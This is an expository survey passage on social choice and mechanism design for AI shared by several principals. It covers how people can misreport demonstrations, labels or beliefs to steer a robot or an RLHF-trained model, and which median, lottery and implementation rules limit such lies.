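This idea grew out of assistance games, in which a robot helps a person without knowing at first what the person wants. Both try to maximise the person's reward, so the person has no reason to mislead the robot. The person may still behave unusually to teach it. In an example from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a demonstrator takes a route past two rewarding places so that the robot learns about each. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales these games to about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms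 for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for the repeated version. Both still assume a single human whose reward the AI shares.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, July 2020) extended the model to several humans who want different things. Each human first gives a demonstration, a sequence of actions in the environment where the robot will later work. The robot infers the humans' rewards from these demonstrations and then acts to maximise their sum. Each demonstration is therefore a kind of ballot, and Gibbard's theorem would apply if demonstrations had no other consequences.

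### Exaggerating by example

A common method of learning from demonstrations describes each one by a few features, such as the minutes spent cleaning. The method assumes that people act almost optimally for a reward that is a weighted sum of these features, and finds the weights that make the demonstrations most likely. With these weights, the robot's expected features equal the average features of the demonstrations.

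Alice can exaggerate, as the owners of the joint fund did when a planner averaged their beliefs. Suppose she wants a household robot to clean for 40 minutes of every hour and Bob wants 20. If both demonstrate honestly, the robot will clean for 30 minutes, but Alice can get 40 by cleaning for the full hour. In general, with *N* demonstrators, Alice's demonstration should come as close as she can make it to *N* times her ideal features minus the total of everyone else's.

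Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, a second paper from December, that a program can find the right false demonstration without searching through every possible sequence of moves. If each of 40 steps allows four moves, there are about 10²⁴ sequences. The program can instead choose how often to make each move from each square at each step, which on a grid of 30 squares means only 4,800 numbers. The features are linear in these numbers, and so are the constraints, which fix where Alice starts and let her leave a square only as often as she enters it. The program therefore minimises a squared distance under linear constraints, which takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

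The July paper calls the resulting demonstration an approximate best reply because closeness to Alice's ideal features is only a proxy for her utility. She must also know what the others demonstrated.

Both papers test the method on a small grid with two simulated humans. In the July paper, the grid had 5 × 6 squares and three features, which the second human weighted 0.9, 1 and 0. Whether lying helped the second human depended on what the first human cared about. When the first human cared only about the first feature, the second did best by being honest. When the first human cared only about the third feature, which the second human did not value, the program found a false demonstration that changed what the robot learned and where it went.

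### Giving demonstrations consequences

Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users in 2016, and pranksters got it to mix racist comments into its tweets in less than a day. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, because offensive posts would have harmed whoever wrote them. People who label answers for a language model are more like the pranksters, in that a labeller faces no penalty for a false label in the model of Kleine Buening and colleagues, which a later section covers.

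The December paper describes this cost with a number, β, which measures how much a human cares about the direct reward from the demonstration compared with the reward from what the robot does afterwards. Each human maximises

β × (reward from own demonstration) + (expected reward from the robot's actions).

Suppose rewards are whole numbers from 0 to *M*. Any demonstration that isn't Alice's best loses her at least 1 in direct reward, which counts as β. The most she can gain by changing the robot's behaviour is *M*. If β is greater than *M*, she should therefore show the robot what she likes best, whatever the others do and however the robot uses the demonstrations. If rewards can be any real numbers, let γ be the smallest gap between anyone's best option and their next best. Lying then loses a person at least βγ, so honesty is dominant when β is greater than *M*/γ. Someone with two equally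 good favourites can still choose strategically between them without lying.

The paper defines *M* as the most reward available in one step, so its bounds hold only for one-step tasks. Over 40 steps with rewards of 0 or 1, a human might give up 1 in the demonstration to gain 40 from the robot. This would benefit the human when β is 2, even though 2 is greater than *M*. For the bounds to hold in longer tasks, *M* and γ have to refer to total rewards. In the December grid test, the second human became honest once β passed about 100, and social welfare then rose significantly.

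The bounds require a large β even for one step. Suppose Alice and Bob each try one of the four options from the earlier example on their own before the AI chooses for both. Alice's favourite is worth 0.4 more to her than her next best option, and Bob's is worth 0.3 more to him. The most either can get is 1, so β must exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The AI's decision would then account for less than a quarter of what each has at stake.

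A smaller β still removes some lies. The December paper considers three people who choose among three options by plurality vote, with ties broken at random and each person's utilities adding up to 1. Lying can help someone only when the other two split their votes between that person's second and third choices. An honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 on average, while a vote for the second choice makes that option win. If votes have no direct consequences, lying helps whenever the second choice is worth more than 1/3, as it is for one third of all possible utilities.

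Suppose that voters also receive the option they vote for, and that this matters as much to them as the group's choice, so β is 1. Someone with utilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would gain 0.07 from the group's choice by lying but lose 0.1 by receiving their second choice instead of their first. Someone with utilities of 0.45, 0.4 and 0.15 would lose only 0.05, and would still lie. The share of utilities for which lying can benefit the voter falls to 1/9. The July paper gave the reduction as 1/9, but working through the cases supports the December figures, which give a reduction of 2/9. The same calculation gives a share of 1/(3 + 6β) for any β, which falls as β rises but never reaches zero.

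### Practice rounds and shared control

The July paper gets a similar result by repetition. In its bandit game, named after slot machines, the humans take turns to pull one of several arms. Each human knows what every arm is worth to them, but the robot sees only which arm they pull. After each human has had *T* turns, the robot takes the arm each one pulled most often to be their favourite, then pulls the arm that most of them favour by that measure.

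To disguise her favourite, Alice would have to pull other arms in at least half of her *T* turns. If her favourite is worth at least ε more than any other arm, she loses at least *T*ε/2 by doing this. The robot's single pull can't be worth more to her than *C*, the value of her favourite, so she has no reason to lie if *T* is greater than 2*C*/ε. With the four options as arms, Alice and Bob would each need seven turns before the robot's one decision.

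If both were honest, Alice would pull *a* every time and Bob would pull *c*, so the robot would never learn that both like *b*, the best option. Fickinger and colleagues prove that this problem appears only with more than one human. A robot that serves one perfectly rational person loses nothing by copying their favourite arm. With several people, its loss can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even if nobody lies.

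They propose sharing control so that people reveal more than their favourites. The robot lets each human choose an arm in turn, but carries out the choice only if that human hasn't chosen the arm before. Since people prefer rewards sooner, they go through the arms from best to worst. An arm earns one point for each first place, half a point for each second place, a third for each third place and so on. The robot finally picks an arm at random, with probability proportional to its points. It also has a 50% chance in total of stopping along the way and picking any arm with equal probability.

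With *M* arms, the best possible welfare is at most a constant times √(*M* log *M*) times the welfare this scheme achieves on average. This guarantee covers the worst case, but the scheme can do badly in ordinary cases. For Alice and Bob, it would choose *a* 28.5% of the time, *b* 24.5%, *c* 27.5% and the nearly worthless *d* 19.5%. Their total utility from the final choice would average 0.96. A coin toss between *a* and *c* would average 1.1, and *b* would give 1.3.

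Actions also don't determine whose utilities should count for more. The bandit game assumes that each person's rewards add up to 1, which is the unit-sum convention again.

### When the AI's decisions matter most

The main weakness of this approach is that β is smallest when the AI is most useful. Fickinger and colleagues note that the weight on the demonstration falls as the robot acts more often. If Alice demonstrates for a week, the AI then acts for a year, and every week matters equally, β is 1/52. In the voting example, a principal could then gain by lying for 32% of possible utilities, compared with 33% when β is 0. Some decisions also allow no demonstration. For example, two states can't each try out a different permanent settlement before their AI chooses one.

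An AI that keeps watching its principals can make pretence harder, because they have to keep it up. Economists and computer scientists study such pretence in Stackelberg games, where a leader announces a policy and a follower responds. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) describes a follower who consistently behaves like someone with different preferences, and *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) shows that the gain from deceiving a learning leader can be arbitrarily large.

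Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, object that such models make lying too easy, because the leader accepts a fake profile at once. They consider a regulator who pays people to travel sustainably and offers more to those who seem reluctant. A keen cyclist could get higher offers by imitating a driver, but she would have to keep driving when she would rather cycle. In a simulation based on real travel choices in London, she lost more than she gained by doing this, whereas lying left her better off when the regulator believed whatever profile she reported.

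Their general result is weaker. After *t* − 1 observed choices, the possible gain is at most proportional to √(*t* − 1), so the theorem guarantees deterrence only in the early rounds. Deterrence is guaranteed for more rounds when profiles are hard to tell apart, but the regulator then also serves honest people less accurately. The model assumes that the traveller keeps to one false profile and doesn't plan ahead, and the largest payment in the simulation was £0.90. States sharing an AI would plan ahead for much larger gains.

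Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, do allow for a follower who plans ahead. They start from the case of a seller who repeatedly offers an item to the same patient buyer. The seller can't earn more by adjusting the price to past purchases than by always charging the best single price, because the buyer will refuse good offers to keep later prices low. At that best price, some type of buyer is indifferent between buying and refusing, so that buyer loses nothing by imitating another type.

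In most other games, a follower does lose something by imitating another type. Albert and colleagues prove that if the follower's payoffs are drawn at random, the probability that the leader can profit from learning approaches 1 as the number of possible types grows. In their proof, the leader watches for many rounds and commits to using what it has learned only in the last round, so a follower would have to pretend throughout for a single reward. In the bandit game, many rounds of practice protect one decision in the same way. The follower must also believe the leader's commitment. Without a commitment they believe, workers may produce less now to avoid harder targets later, which economists call the ratchet effect.

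### Small sacrifices as an investment

People change their behaviour when they know an algorithm is learning from it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with 750 people and a custom music player. Participants told that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes clicked those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it mainly used listening time. Nearly half said they did similar things on real platforms, and some ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones. Most of this behaviour is meant to help the algorithm find what they want, and it doesn't harm other users. But it shows that ordinary people will give up a little enjoyment now to influence what the algorithm chooses later.

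How much principals will give up depends on how far ahead they look. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) presents a theoretical model of users who must turn down tempting content to get recommendations they value more. Only users who look beyond a critical horizon find this worthwhile, but adding a small costly signal, such as an extra click, shortens that horizon considerably. For a shared AI, this means that the sacrifice needed for a false demonstration deters impatient principals best, while a firm or state with long-term plans may find it worthwhile. A small costly signal that helps honest principals express themselves could also help dishonest ones mislead the AI.

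### Reading beliefs from actions

Learning from actions doesn't remove the problem of state-dependent utility. If Alice takes the long way round in a demonstration, it may be because she enjoys the view or because she expects the short way to be blocked. She would have to take the longer route to fake either reason, but the AI would still have to work out which reason explains her choice.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review decades of work on this problem, in which people's patience is unknown along with their beliefs and utilities. With ten states and three actions, Rawat and Rust's model has 321 unknowns, 300 of them about beliefs, but even complete knowledge of how someone behaves supplies only 20 independent numbers. Several explanations therefore fit the behaviour equally well, and they can predict different behaviour once the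 environment changes, as it would when a powerful AI began to act in it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) found the same ambiguity when people may have false beliefs and the observer sees only a few actions.

Economists usually solve this by assuming that people's beliefs are correct. That won't work for principals who disagree about the facts, since at least one of them must be wrong. The opposite solution is to find a setting where the rewards are obvious. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that inferred what servers believed about their chances with different serves by assuming that each server wanted only to win the game. An AI might learn some of its principals' beliefs this way, but only about situations where they have already had to act and everyone knows what they wanted.

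The AI could also create informative situations itself. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove that watching someone respond to one fixed policy can leave their rewards unclear, however long it lasts. In their algorithm, the leader varies its policy to draw out more revealing responses. After *K* interactions, the leader's loss from acting on what it has learned is roughly proportional to 1/√*K*. This result applies to tastes, and the proof assumes that the follower responds to each policy in their own immediate interest, with some random error. A principal who recognised the tests could instead respond in ways that mislead the AI.

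## The view that limiting the gain from lying is enough

An AI may not have to make honesty every principal's best policy. If lying can gain a principal only a little, few may bother to work out a false report that benefits them. This is the reasoning behind approximately strategyproof rules. Many of them use medians, which resist exaggeration better than averages do.

### Medians and fixed votes

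Suppose five people share a household robot and want it to clean for 10, 20, 30, 45 and 55 minutes of every hour. The average is 32 minutes, and the median, or middle number, is 30. If the person who wants 45 reports 60, the average rises to 35 but the median stays at 30. That person can move the median only by reporting less than 30, which lowers it. The people who want 10, 20 or 55 minutes can likewise only move the median further from what they want, and the person who wants 30 already has it.

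This assumes that preferences are single-peaked, which means everyone has one favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it in either direction. If the person who wants 45 preferred 20 to 30, they could get 20 by reporting 0. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem assumes that people may rank the options in any order, so it doesn't cover this narrower case.

Hervé Moulin worked out in 1980 which other rules are strategyproof for single-peaked preferences, and *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) restates his result. Every strategyproof rule that treats people alike takes the median of their reports and some votes that the designer fixes in advance. If the rule must also give people whatever they unanimously want, it needs *n* − 1 fixed votes for *n* people. With five people, two fixed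 votes at 0 and two at 60 cancel out, so the rule picks the ordinary median, but if all four are at 60, it picks the highest report.

With two owners, the robot takes the median of their reports and one fixed vote. If the fixed vote is 30 minutes, Alice wants 40 and Bob wants 20, the robot cleans for 30. If Bob wants 50 instead, it cleans for 40, and both owners have reported honestly. Averaging their reports would also give 40 minutes in the second case, but only because both would exaggerate, with Bob reporting 60 and Alice 20.

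Unequal owners can have two fixed votes, one for when Alice reports the higher number and one for when Bob does. Votes of 50 and 10 favour Alice, and with votes of 60 and 0 she always gets her way. But when the owners' wishes lie on opposite sides of the fixed vote that applies, that vote decides the outcome, so they have to agree on it beforehand.

### What one labeller can do

A language model's replies vary in many ways, and developers have to infer what people want from noisy choices. Kleine Buening and colleagues study this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training models on people's judgements. Each of *k* labellers sees *n* pairs of replies and says which reply in each pair is better. A reply has *d* known features, such as accuracy or length, and a labeller's reward for it is a weighted sum of those features. The larger the difference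 in reward, the more reliably the labeller picks the reply with the higher reward. A strategic labeller answers as if their weights were different from their true ones.

When a method maximises total reported reward, a single liar can do great harm to the others while gaining very little. Suppose weights can be as high as 10. Ten labellers care only about accuracy and an eleventh cares only about humour, each with a weight of 1. Reply A scores 0.9999 for accuracy and 0 for everything else. Reply B scores 0 for accuracy, 0.01 for humour and 0.99995 for rhyme, which nobody cares about. If everyone is honest, A wins by 9.999 to 0.01. If the eleventh labeller claims to care only about rhyme, with a weight of 10, B wins by 9.9995 to 9.999. The liar gains 0.01, and the other ten lose 9.999 in total.

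The example depends on the honest labellers caring so little that one person can claim to care as much as all ten of them combined. If each of them had put a weight of 10 on accuracy, the lie would have failed. Rescaling everyone's rewards to run from 0 to 1 would also have stopped it, though other lies still work after rescaling.

Demanding full strategyproofness can do just as much harm. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with *k* labellers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible welfare in the worst case. The worst case resembles Dutta and colleagues' example, in which people have different favourites but share a second choice. If everyone values that choice almost as much as their favourite, and values the other replies at almost nothing, it yields nearly *k* times the welfare of any favourite. When each reply has its own feature, labellers can rank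 the replies in any order, so Gibbard's theorem applies. A strategyproof method can then select the shared second choice only through rules that choose between two fixed replies, and those two will rarely include it when there are many possible replies.

The limit is one half for two principals and a thousandth for 1,000.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that gives up exact strategyproofness. It has four steps:

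1. For each labeller, find the weights that make their choices most likely.
2. Draw a region around those weights that probably contains the ones the labeller answered with. The region shrinks as the labeller judges more pairs.
3. Pick one set of weights from each labeller's region and take the median for each feature. Do this for every possible combination of picks.
4. Score each policy by the lowest reward it would get under any of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

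The guarantees need the strong assumption that the average feature values the AI's policies can achieve form a box, meaning that the AI can set each feature anywhere in a range without affecting the others. For example, it could make replies humorous without making them less accurate. In a box, the best policy sets each feature with a positive weight to its maximum and each one with a negative weight to its minimum. Only the signs of the median weights matter, so with perfect data and an odd number of labellers, the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature. Majority votes between two options are strategyproof, so the method avoids the 1/*k* limit.

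Limited data make a small lie useful. A labeller who mildly likes humour might worry that the estimate of their weight will come out negative by chance, and exaggerate to make sure it doesn't. This kind of exaggeration is harmless, because it only protects the correct sign. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the gain from any lie is at most

*C* · *κ* · √((*d* + log(*k*/*δ*)) / *n*),

so judging four times as many pairs roughly halves the limit. Here *κ* measures how well the labeller's pairs cover all the policies the AI might adopt. If no pair differed in accuracy, for example, the choices would reveal nothing about it and there would be no limit at all. Labellers can't influence *κ*, because someone else selects the pairs.

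The constant *C* includes a factor that grows exponentially with the strength of people's preferences. This factor is about 5 if the largest possible reward is 1, and about 150 if it is 5. People with strong preferences almost always choose the same way, so it is hard to infer from their choices exactly how strong those preferences are.

A second bound covers the welfare lost compared with the best policy. Apart from constants, it is

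√(*d* log(*k*/*δ*) / *k*) + *k* · *κ*\* · √((*d* + log(*k*/*δ*)) / *n*),

where *κ*\* measures how well the pairs cover the best policy. The first term comes from using a median instead of an average and shrinks only with more labellers. The second shrinks with more data, but ten times as many labellers would each have to judge about a hundred times as many pairs to keep it constant.

The proof of the first term assumes that the median of many labellers' weights approaches their average. This is true when the weights are spread symmetrically around the average, but not in general. Suppose 60% of labellers slightly dislike humour, with a weight of −0.1, and 40% love it, with a weight of 1. The average is 0.34, so humour raises welfare. The median is −0.1 however many labellers there are, so the AI avoids humour. In such cases the method doesn't approach the best policy.

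All these results are theorems, and Kleine Buening and colleagues ran no experiments to see how people would behave under the method.

### Beliefs about ordered outcomes

Medians can also combine beliefs, but the median probabilities of several outcomes may not add up to 100%, as with the three cake colours. Laraki and Varloot avoid this problem when the outcomes have a natural order, such as the size of a volcanic eruption. For each threshold, they ask each person how likely the outcome is to be no larger, and take the median answer.

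Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol report these probabilities for the size of an eruption. The last row gives the group's probabilities under this rule.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Bob | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Carol | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Group | 20% | 30% | 50% |

The three owners' probabilities that the eruption will be small are 10%, 20% and 30%, so the median is 20%. Their probabilities that it will be medium or smaller are 50%, 40% and 80%, so the median is 50%. Subtraction then gives a 30% probability of a medium eruption and a 50% probability of a larger one. Subtraction can never give a negative probability, because each owner's probability never falls from one threshold to the next, so the median doesn't either. If the three owners were each certain of a different size, the group would be certain of a medium eruption.

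Laraki and Varloot call a rule level-strategyproof if nobody can bring the group's probability at any threshold closer to their own by reporting falsely. Under such a rule, if Bob thinks a large eruption is 60% likely and the group's figure is 50%, he can't raise the group's figure even by claiming to be certain.

This doesn't contradict Dietrich and List's impossibility theorem, which requires protection for every statement, because the rule protects only statements about thresholds. Alice gives a medium eruption a 40% chance, and the group gives it 30%. If she falsely reports 10%, 50% and 40%, the group's figure for a medium eruption rises to 40%, which matches her belief, but its figure for a large eruption falls from 50%, which also matched her belief, to 40%. The rule therefore suits decisions that depend on a threshold, such as whether to evacuate a town if the chance of a large eruption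 exceeds 30%, but is less suitable when the middle of the scale matters most.

Order also matters for judging how wrong a forecast is. Under the usual measures of distance between probability distributions, someone certain of the smallest eruption is as far from someone certain of the next size up as from someone certain of the largest. Comparing the probabilities they give to the eruption exceeding each size threshold makes the disagreement with the person certain of the largest greater.

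Laraki and Varloot also describe a version with fixed votes at 1/*n*, 2/*n* and so on, the same values that appeared when owners of a joint fund manipulated an average. If three people are each certain of a different size, this version gives each size a probability of one third, while the ordinary median ignores two of the three.

These rules encourage people to report the result they want, even if they don't believe it. Laraki and Varloot mention conflicts of interest on the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration. A committee member with shares in a drug company may want the group to put the risk of side effects at zero, whatever the evidence, and would report zero under a median rule. The median limits the damage one such member can do, but it doesn't reveal what they believe.

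### Turning decisions into two-way choices

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) find exactly strategyproof rules by describing policies in terms of their impact. They assume that the AI chooses between two replies to each query, and that each person's reward is again a weighted sum of features. A policy's impact is how much more or less of each feature it delivers, on average, than choosing at random would. A person's welfare is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by the weight that person gives the feature, so it doesn't depend on anything else about the policy.

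One family of rules holds a separate vote on each query. The AI uses a person's reported weights only to determine which reply they prefer, and more votes for a reply never make it less likely. Since welfare adds up across queries, reporting honestly gives a person the best vote on every query, and they gain nothing by exaggerating. The family includes majority voting and random dictatorship. A single model that randomizes its replies can match the average impact of a random dictatorship as closely as desired.

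Wojtowicz and colleagues explain that the classical theorems don't apply to these rules because their model allows a smaller range of preferences. It also helps that each query offers only two replies, so there is no compromise reply that the rule could fail to pick. If there were three or more replies, and no limit on how people might value them, Hylland's theorem would leave only random dictatorship. Kleine Buening and colleagues' box is similar to the two-reply case, since every feature in it is in effect a choice between two extremes.

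Separate votes still ignore how much people care. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare. The worst cases arise when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite, as with the labellers who disagreed about humour. Such cases did not dominate in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model replies, and the strategyproof rule lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare. Some people still ended up worse off than if the model had chosen at random. The people who made those choices had no reason to lie, so the data can be used to estimate how much welfare the rule loses, but not how well it would prevent lying.

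Ordinary RLHF is strategyproof in one special case. If labellers always pick the reply they prefer, and the model faces the same mix of queries in use as in training, its average impact is the same as if it had chosen a random labeller for each query and followed their choice. Here each label counts only as a vote. The labeller who lied about rhyme could gain by exaggerating because the method in that story estimates how much each labeller cares and adds up the results.

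### Capping what a group can achieve

Developers usually also train the model to favour the replies that score highest. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that standard reward learning then works much like the Borda count, which ranks each reply by how often people would prefer it to a random alternative. An example from Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, illustrates a well-known weakness of the Borda count.

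Suppose 30% of people rank three replies x, y, z, another 45% rank them y, x, z, and the remaining 25% rank them z, x, y. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, x wins with an average of 1.3 points, against 1.2 for y and 0.5 for z. If the 45% understate x by ranking it last, just as Alice understated the compromise, x drops to 0.85 and y wins.

Kim and colleagues replace the winner with a lottery over replies. They compare each reply with every other, find the lowest share of people who prefer it in any comparison, and make its probability proportional to that share. People prefer their favourite reply in every comparison, so a reply's lowest share is at least the share of people whose favourite it is.

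| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest share, honest reports | 55% | 45% | 25% |
| Probability, honest reports | 44% | 36% | 20% |
| Lowest share, after the lie | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| Probability, after the lie | 30% | 45% | 25% |

The same lie now raises the chance of y from 36% to 45% instead of making it certain. It also makes z more likely, so the group gains only if x is worth less to it than about 64% of the difference between its best and worst replies.

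In general, if a group makes up a share *w* of the population, lying can't raise the probability of its favourite above (1 + *w*)/2. Kim and colleagues point out that this guarantee is not strategyproofness. The impossibility theorems don't rule it out because it requires only that a group lacks complete control, not that honesty is anyone's best policy. It also limits the final probability instead of the gain, and the limit can be high. For the group of 45% it is 72.5%, although a more detailed formula gives the 45% in the table.

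Kim and colleagues tested the rule on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people. One group's lie raised its favourite film's chance of being recommended by an average of 6.1 percentage points under standard RLHF, but by less than 0.1 under one version of the rule. Proportionality made the recommendations less popular. People preferred the RLHF choice to a random film 78% of the time, compared with 60% for the most proportional version of the rule.

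### Honesty under an ordered dictatorship

In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) make a claim that sounds stronger. They study a model that repeatedly trains on its own output. In each round, the model's owner filters the output, the model trains on what remains, and the public decides which of the new outputs to share and keep. Falahati and colleagues prove that honesty is weakly dominant for both the owner and the public, which makes the process strategyproof.

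Their other theorems suggest that the public is honest because lying can't get it anything the owner doesn't already want. In the long run, only the owner's favourite outputs survive, and among these only the ones the public likes best. If the owner has just one favourite, the public has no influence. This is an ordered dictatorship, with the public as Gibbard's "prime henchman", so it is not an exception to the impossibility theorems.

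The result also covers only the process's end point, so a public that cares about the outputs along the way might still have a reason to lie. Falahati and colleagues tested the process with small GPT-2 models and simulated preferences for sentence length. When the public wanted longer sentences than the owner did, the average length settled at about four words, near the top of the owner's range. The test shows which side wins when both report their real preferences, as the simulated sides always did, but not whether either would lie.

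### Many principals or two

Limiting the gain from lying seems easier when many people share the AI. Suppose 1,000 residents share cleaning robots, which work for the average number of minutes per hour that the residents request. Requests can run from 0 to 60, so nobody can change the average by more than 0.06 minutes, or about four seconds. Even a rule that is easy to manipulate therefore becomes approximately strategyproof when enough people use it.

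But when many people lie for small gains, the combined effect can be large. If 700 residents want 24 minutes and 300 want 48, honest requests average 31.2 minutes. Each of the 300 has a slight reason to ask for 60, and each of the 700 to ask for less than 24. In equilibrium the average falls to 24, although no single resident could have moved it by more than four seconds.

The argument therefore works only if the drawbacks of lying outweigh the gain. This is plausible for a labeller who would have to guess what thousands of others will say, or who dislikes lying. It is less plausible when someone organises the lie for others, as a party or company could. In Kim and colleagues' example, 45% of the population can change the Borda winner if they all follow the same simple instruction, and limits on what one person can gain don't protect against this.

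Two or three powerful principals resemble organised groups more than individual labellers. Each has a large share of the influence, has the resources to study the others, and may know roughly what they will report. If two equal principals used the residents' average, each could move the result by up to 30 minutes. Kim and colleagues' limit would be 75% for each of two equal principals and 67% for each of three.

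Kleine Buening and colleagues' limit on the gain from lying barely depends on the number of labellers, so two states could make it small by judging enough pairs of replies. However, the first term of the welfare bound doesn't shrink with more data. With two principals, the median is also the average, which gives each a reason to exaggerate, so they again need a fixed vote added to their own.

Suppose that the fixed vote is 0 for every feature, and that if the median weight is 0, the AI leaves the feature at 0, the middle of its range from −1 to 1. Alice's weights on two features are 0.9 and −0.1, and Bob's are −0.1 and 0.9. They disagree about both features, so the AI leaves both at 0 and each principal gets a utility of 0. Setting both features to 1 would have given each of them 0.8. The rule gives them no reason to lie, but it doesn't make this trade because it ignores how much each of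 them cares. A third principal would break the ties, but two allies could then outvote the third on every feature, however much the third cared.

Kim and colleagues' lottery does better on the four-option example from earlier. It gives a, b and c a one-third chance each, for an average total utility of 1.17, compared with 1.3 from always choosing b. Alice can raise the chance of a to one half by ranking b last, but this removes b, the compromise, from the lottery and lowers her expected utility from 0.53 to 0.50.

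How small the gain from lying must be to deter it also depends on the stakes. If a decision is worth $100 billion to a state, a rule that limits the gain from lying to 1% of that still lets the state gain up to $1 billion, far more than it would cost to hire people to work out which lie to tell.

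## Where these views part, and the evidence

The views described so far differ in their assumptions about what principals know about one another, whether the AI should let them bet on their disagreements, and what people do when lying would benefit them. Each of these is at least partly a question of fact.

### Principals who know each other's beliefs

Strategyproof rules do not use what principals know about each other. If the principals know one another's beliefs and the AI does not, the AI can ask each principal about the others. The economist Eric Maskin worked out when this can succeed. A rule is Nash-implementable if the AI can set up a game in which every equilibrium leads to the outcome the rule prescribes, whatever the principals' true preferences. This is a stronger condition than the revelation principle provides, since that principle guarantees an honest equilibrium but also allows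 bad ones.

Maskin showed that any such rule must be monotonic. If a monotonic rule picks *x*, it still picks *x* after people's preferences change, as long as no alternative moves above *x* for anyone.

Chambers and colleagues work out what this means for their joint fund, whose owners share a goal and differ only about probabilities. There, a rule is monotonic exactly when it satisfies a condition they call recursive invariance, which requires the group's probabilities to stay the same if any of the owners move part or all of the way towards them. The condition is the same whatever the owners' common attitude to risk. Averaging violates this condition. If Alice puts the probability of an event at 90% and Bob puts it at 10%, the average is 50%, but if Alice moves to 50%, the average falls to 30%. The median satisfies the condition, because owners who move towards the median never cross it.

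With more than two possibilities, the geometric median also works for an odd number of owners. It is the set of probabilities with the smallest total distance from the owners' own probabilities. If three owners are each certain of a different colour for a cake, the geometric median gives each colour a probability of one third, whereas taking the median for each colour separately gives every colour zero.

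Chambers and colleagues prove that, with at least three owners, recursive invariance is enough if the rule also satisfies "no veto power", which means that the group adopts any belief held by all the owners but one. The game in their proof works as follows:

1. Each owner reports the beliefs of all the owners and names a whole number.
2. If all the reports match, the AI applies the rule to them.
3. If all but one match, the AI looks at what the rule would choose under the dissenter's version. It grants this only if the dissenter wouldn't prefer it, going by the beliefs that the others attribute to the dissenter. Otherwise it follows the others' version.
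4. If the reports differ more widely, the AI follows whoever named the highest number.

Suppose the AI uses the median, and the owners truly put state 1 at 30%, 50% and 80%. If every owner reports these three figures, nobody gains by dissenting, because the AI grants a dissenter's request only if it wouldn't benefit someone with the beliefs reported for them, which here are their true beliefs. Suppose instead that every owner reports 30%, 70% and 80%, for a median of 70%. The middle owner can dissent by giving the true figures. Someone who believed 70% wouldn't want the group to adopt 50%, so the AI grants the request. This makes the middle owner, who believes 50%, better off, so the false consensus is not an equilibrium.

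With two states, the AI could take the median of what owners report about themselves, which is strategyproof. The game is more useful with three or more states, where Chambers and colleagues leave open whether any good strategyproof rule exists for the fund. The game's fourth step is meant to prevent unwanted equilibria, since everyone would want to name a higher number. Countries are unlikely to sign a treaty that lets whoever names the biggest number decide.

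The proof also fails for two principals. When Alice and Bob contradict each other, neither is a lone dissenter, so the AI can't tell which of them to disbelieve. Some rules can still be implemented. When principals exaggerate to an AI that averages their reported beliefs, every equilibrium of the game has the same result, even with two principals. The game therefore implements that result, though it differs from the average of their true beliefs.

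Mutual knowledge helps less with utilities. Doubling Alice's utilities changes none of her preferences, so she would play any game the same way, and the AI could not learn her scale even if Bob knew it. A rule that rescales everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 isn't monotonic either. In the four-option example, suppose Alice came to see d as a catastrophe, and her utility for it fell from 0.1 to −9.4. No option has risen above b for her, so a monotonic rule would still pick b. But her rescaled utilities become 0.96 for b and 0.90 for c, and c now has the higher total, 1.90 to b's 1.66.

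### Principals who have to guess

Critch and Russell assume that the principals know each other's priors, though they write in a footnote that a slightly weaker condition is enough, namely that the principals have reached a lasting disagreement that the AI can't mediate. They call for methods that help principals share information, perhaps in exchange for changes to their weights. They also want bargaining models to allow for some transparency, since people and institutions can partly detect one another's intentions.

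The principals' statements to each other would not provide this transparency. In the cake example, Alice gains 2 units by claiming to be only 50% sure of red, and if Bob will help choose the policy, she has the same reason to lie to him as to the robot. Evidence from before the negotiation, such as a state's internal forecasts or a firm's past investments, would be harder to fake.

The assumption also means that different evidence, a common source of disagreement, can't by itself explain why Alice and Bob disagree. Robert Aumann proved that if two people start with the same prior and their current probabilities are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. So if Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs in this sense and still disagree, they must have started from different priors.

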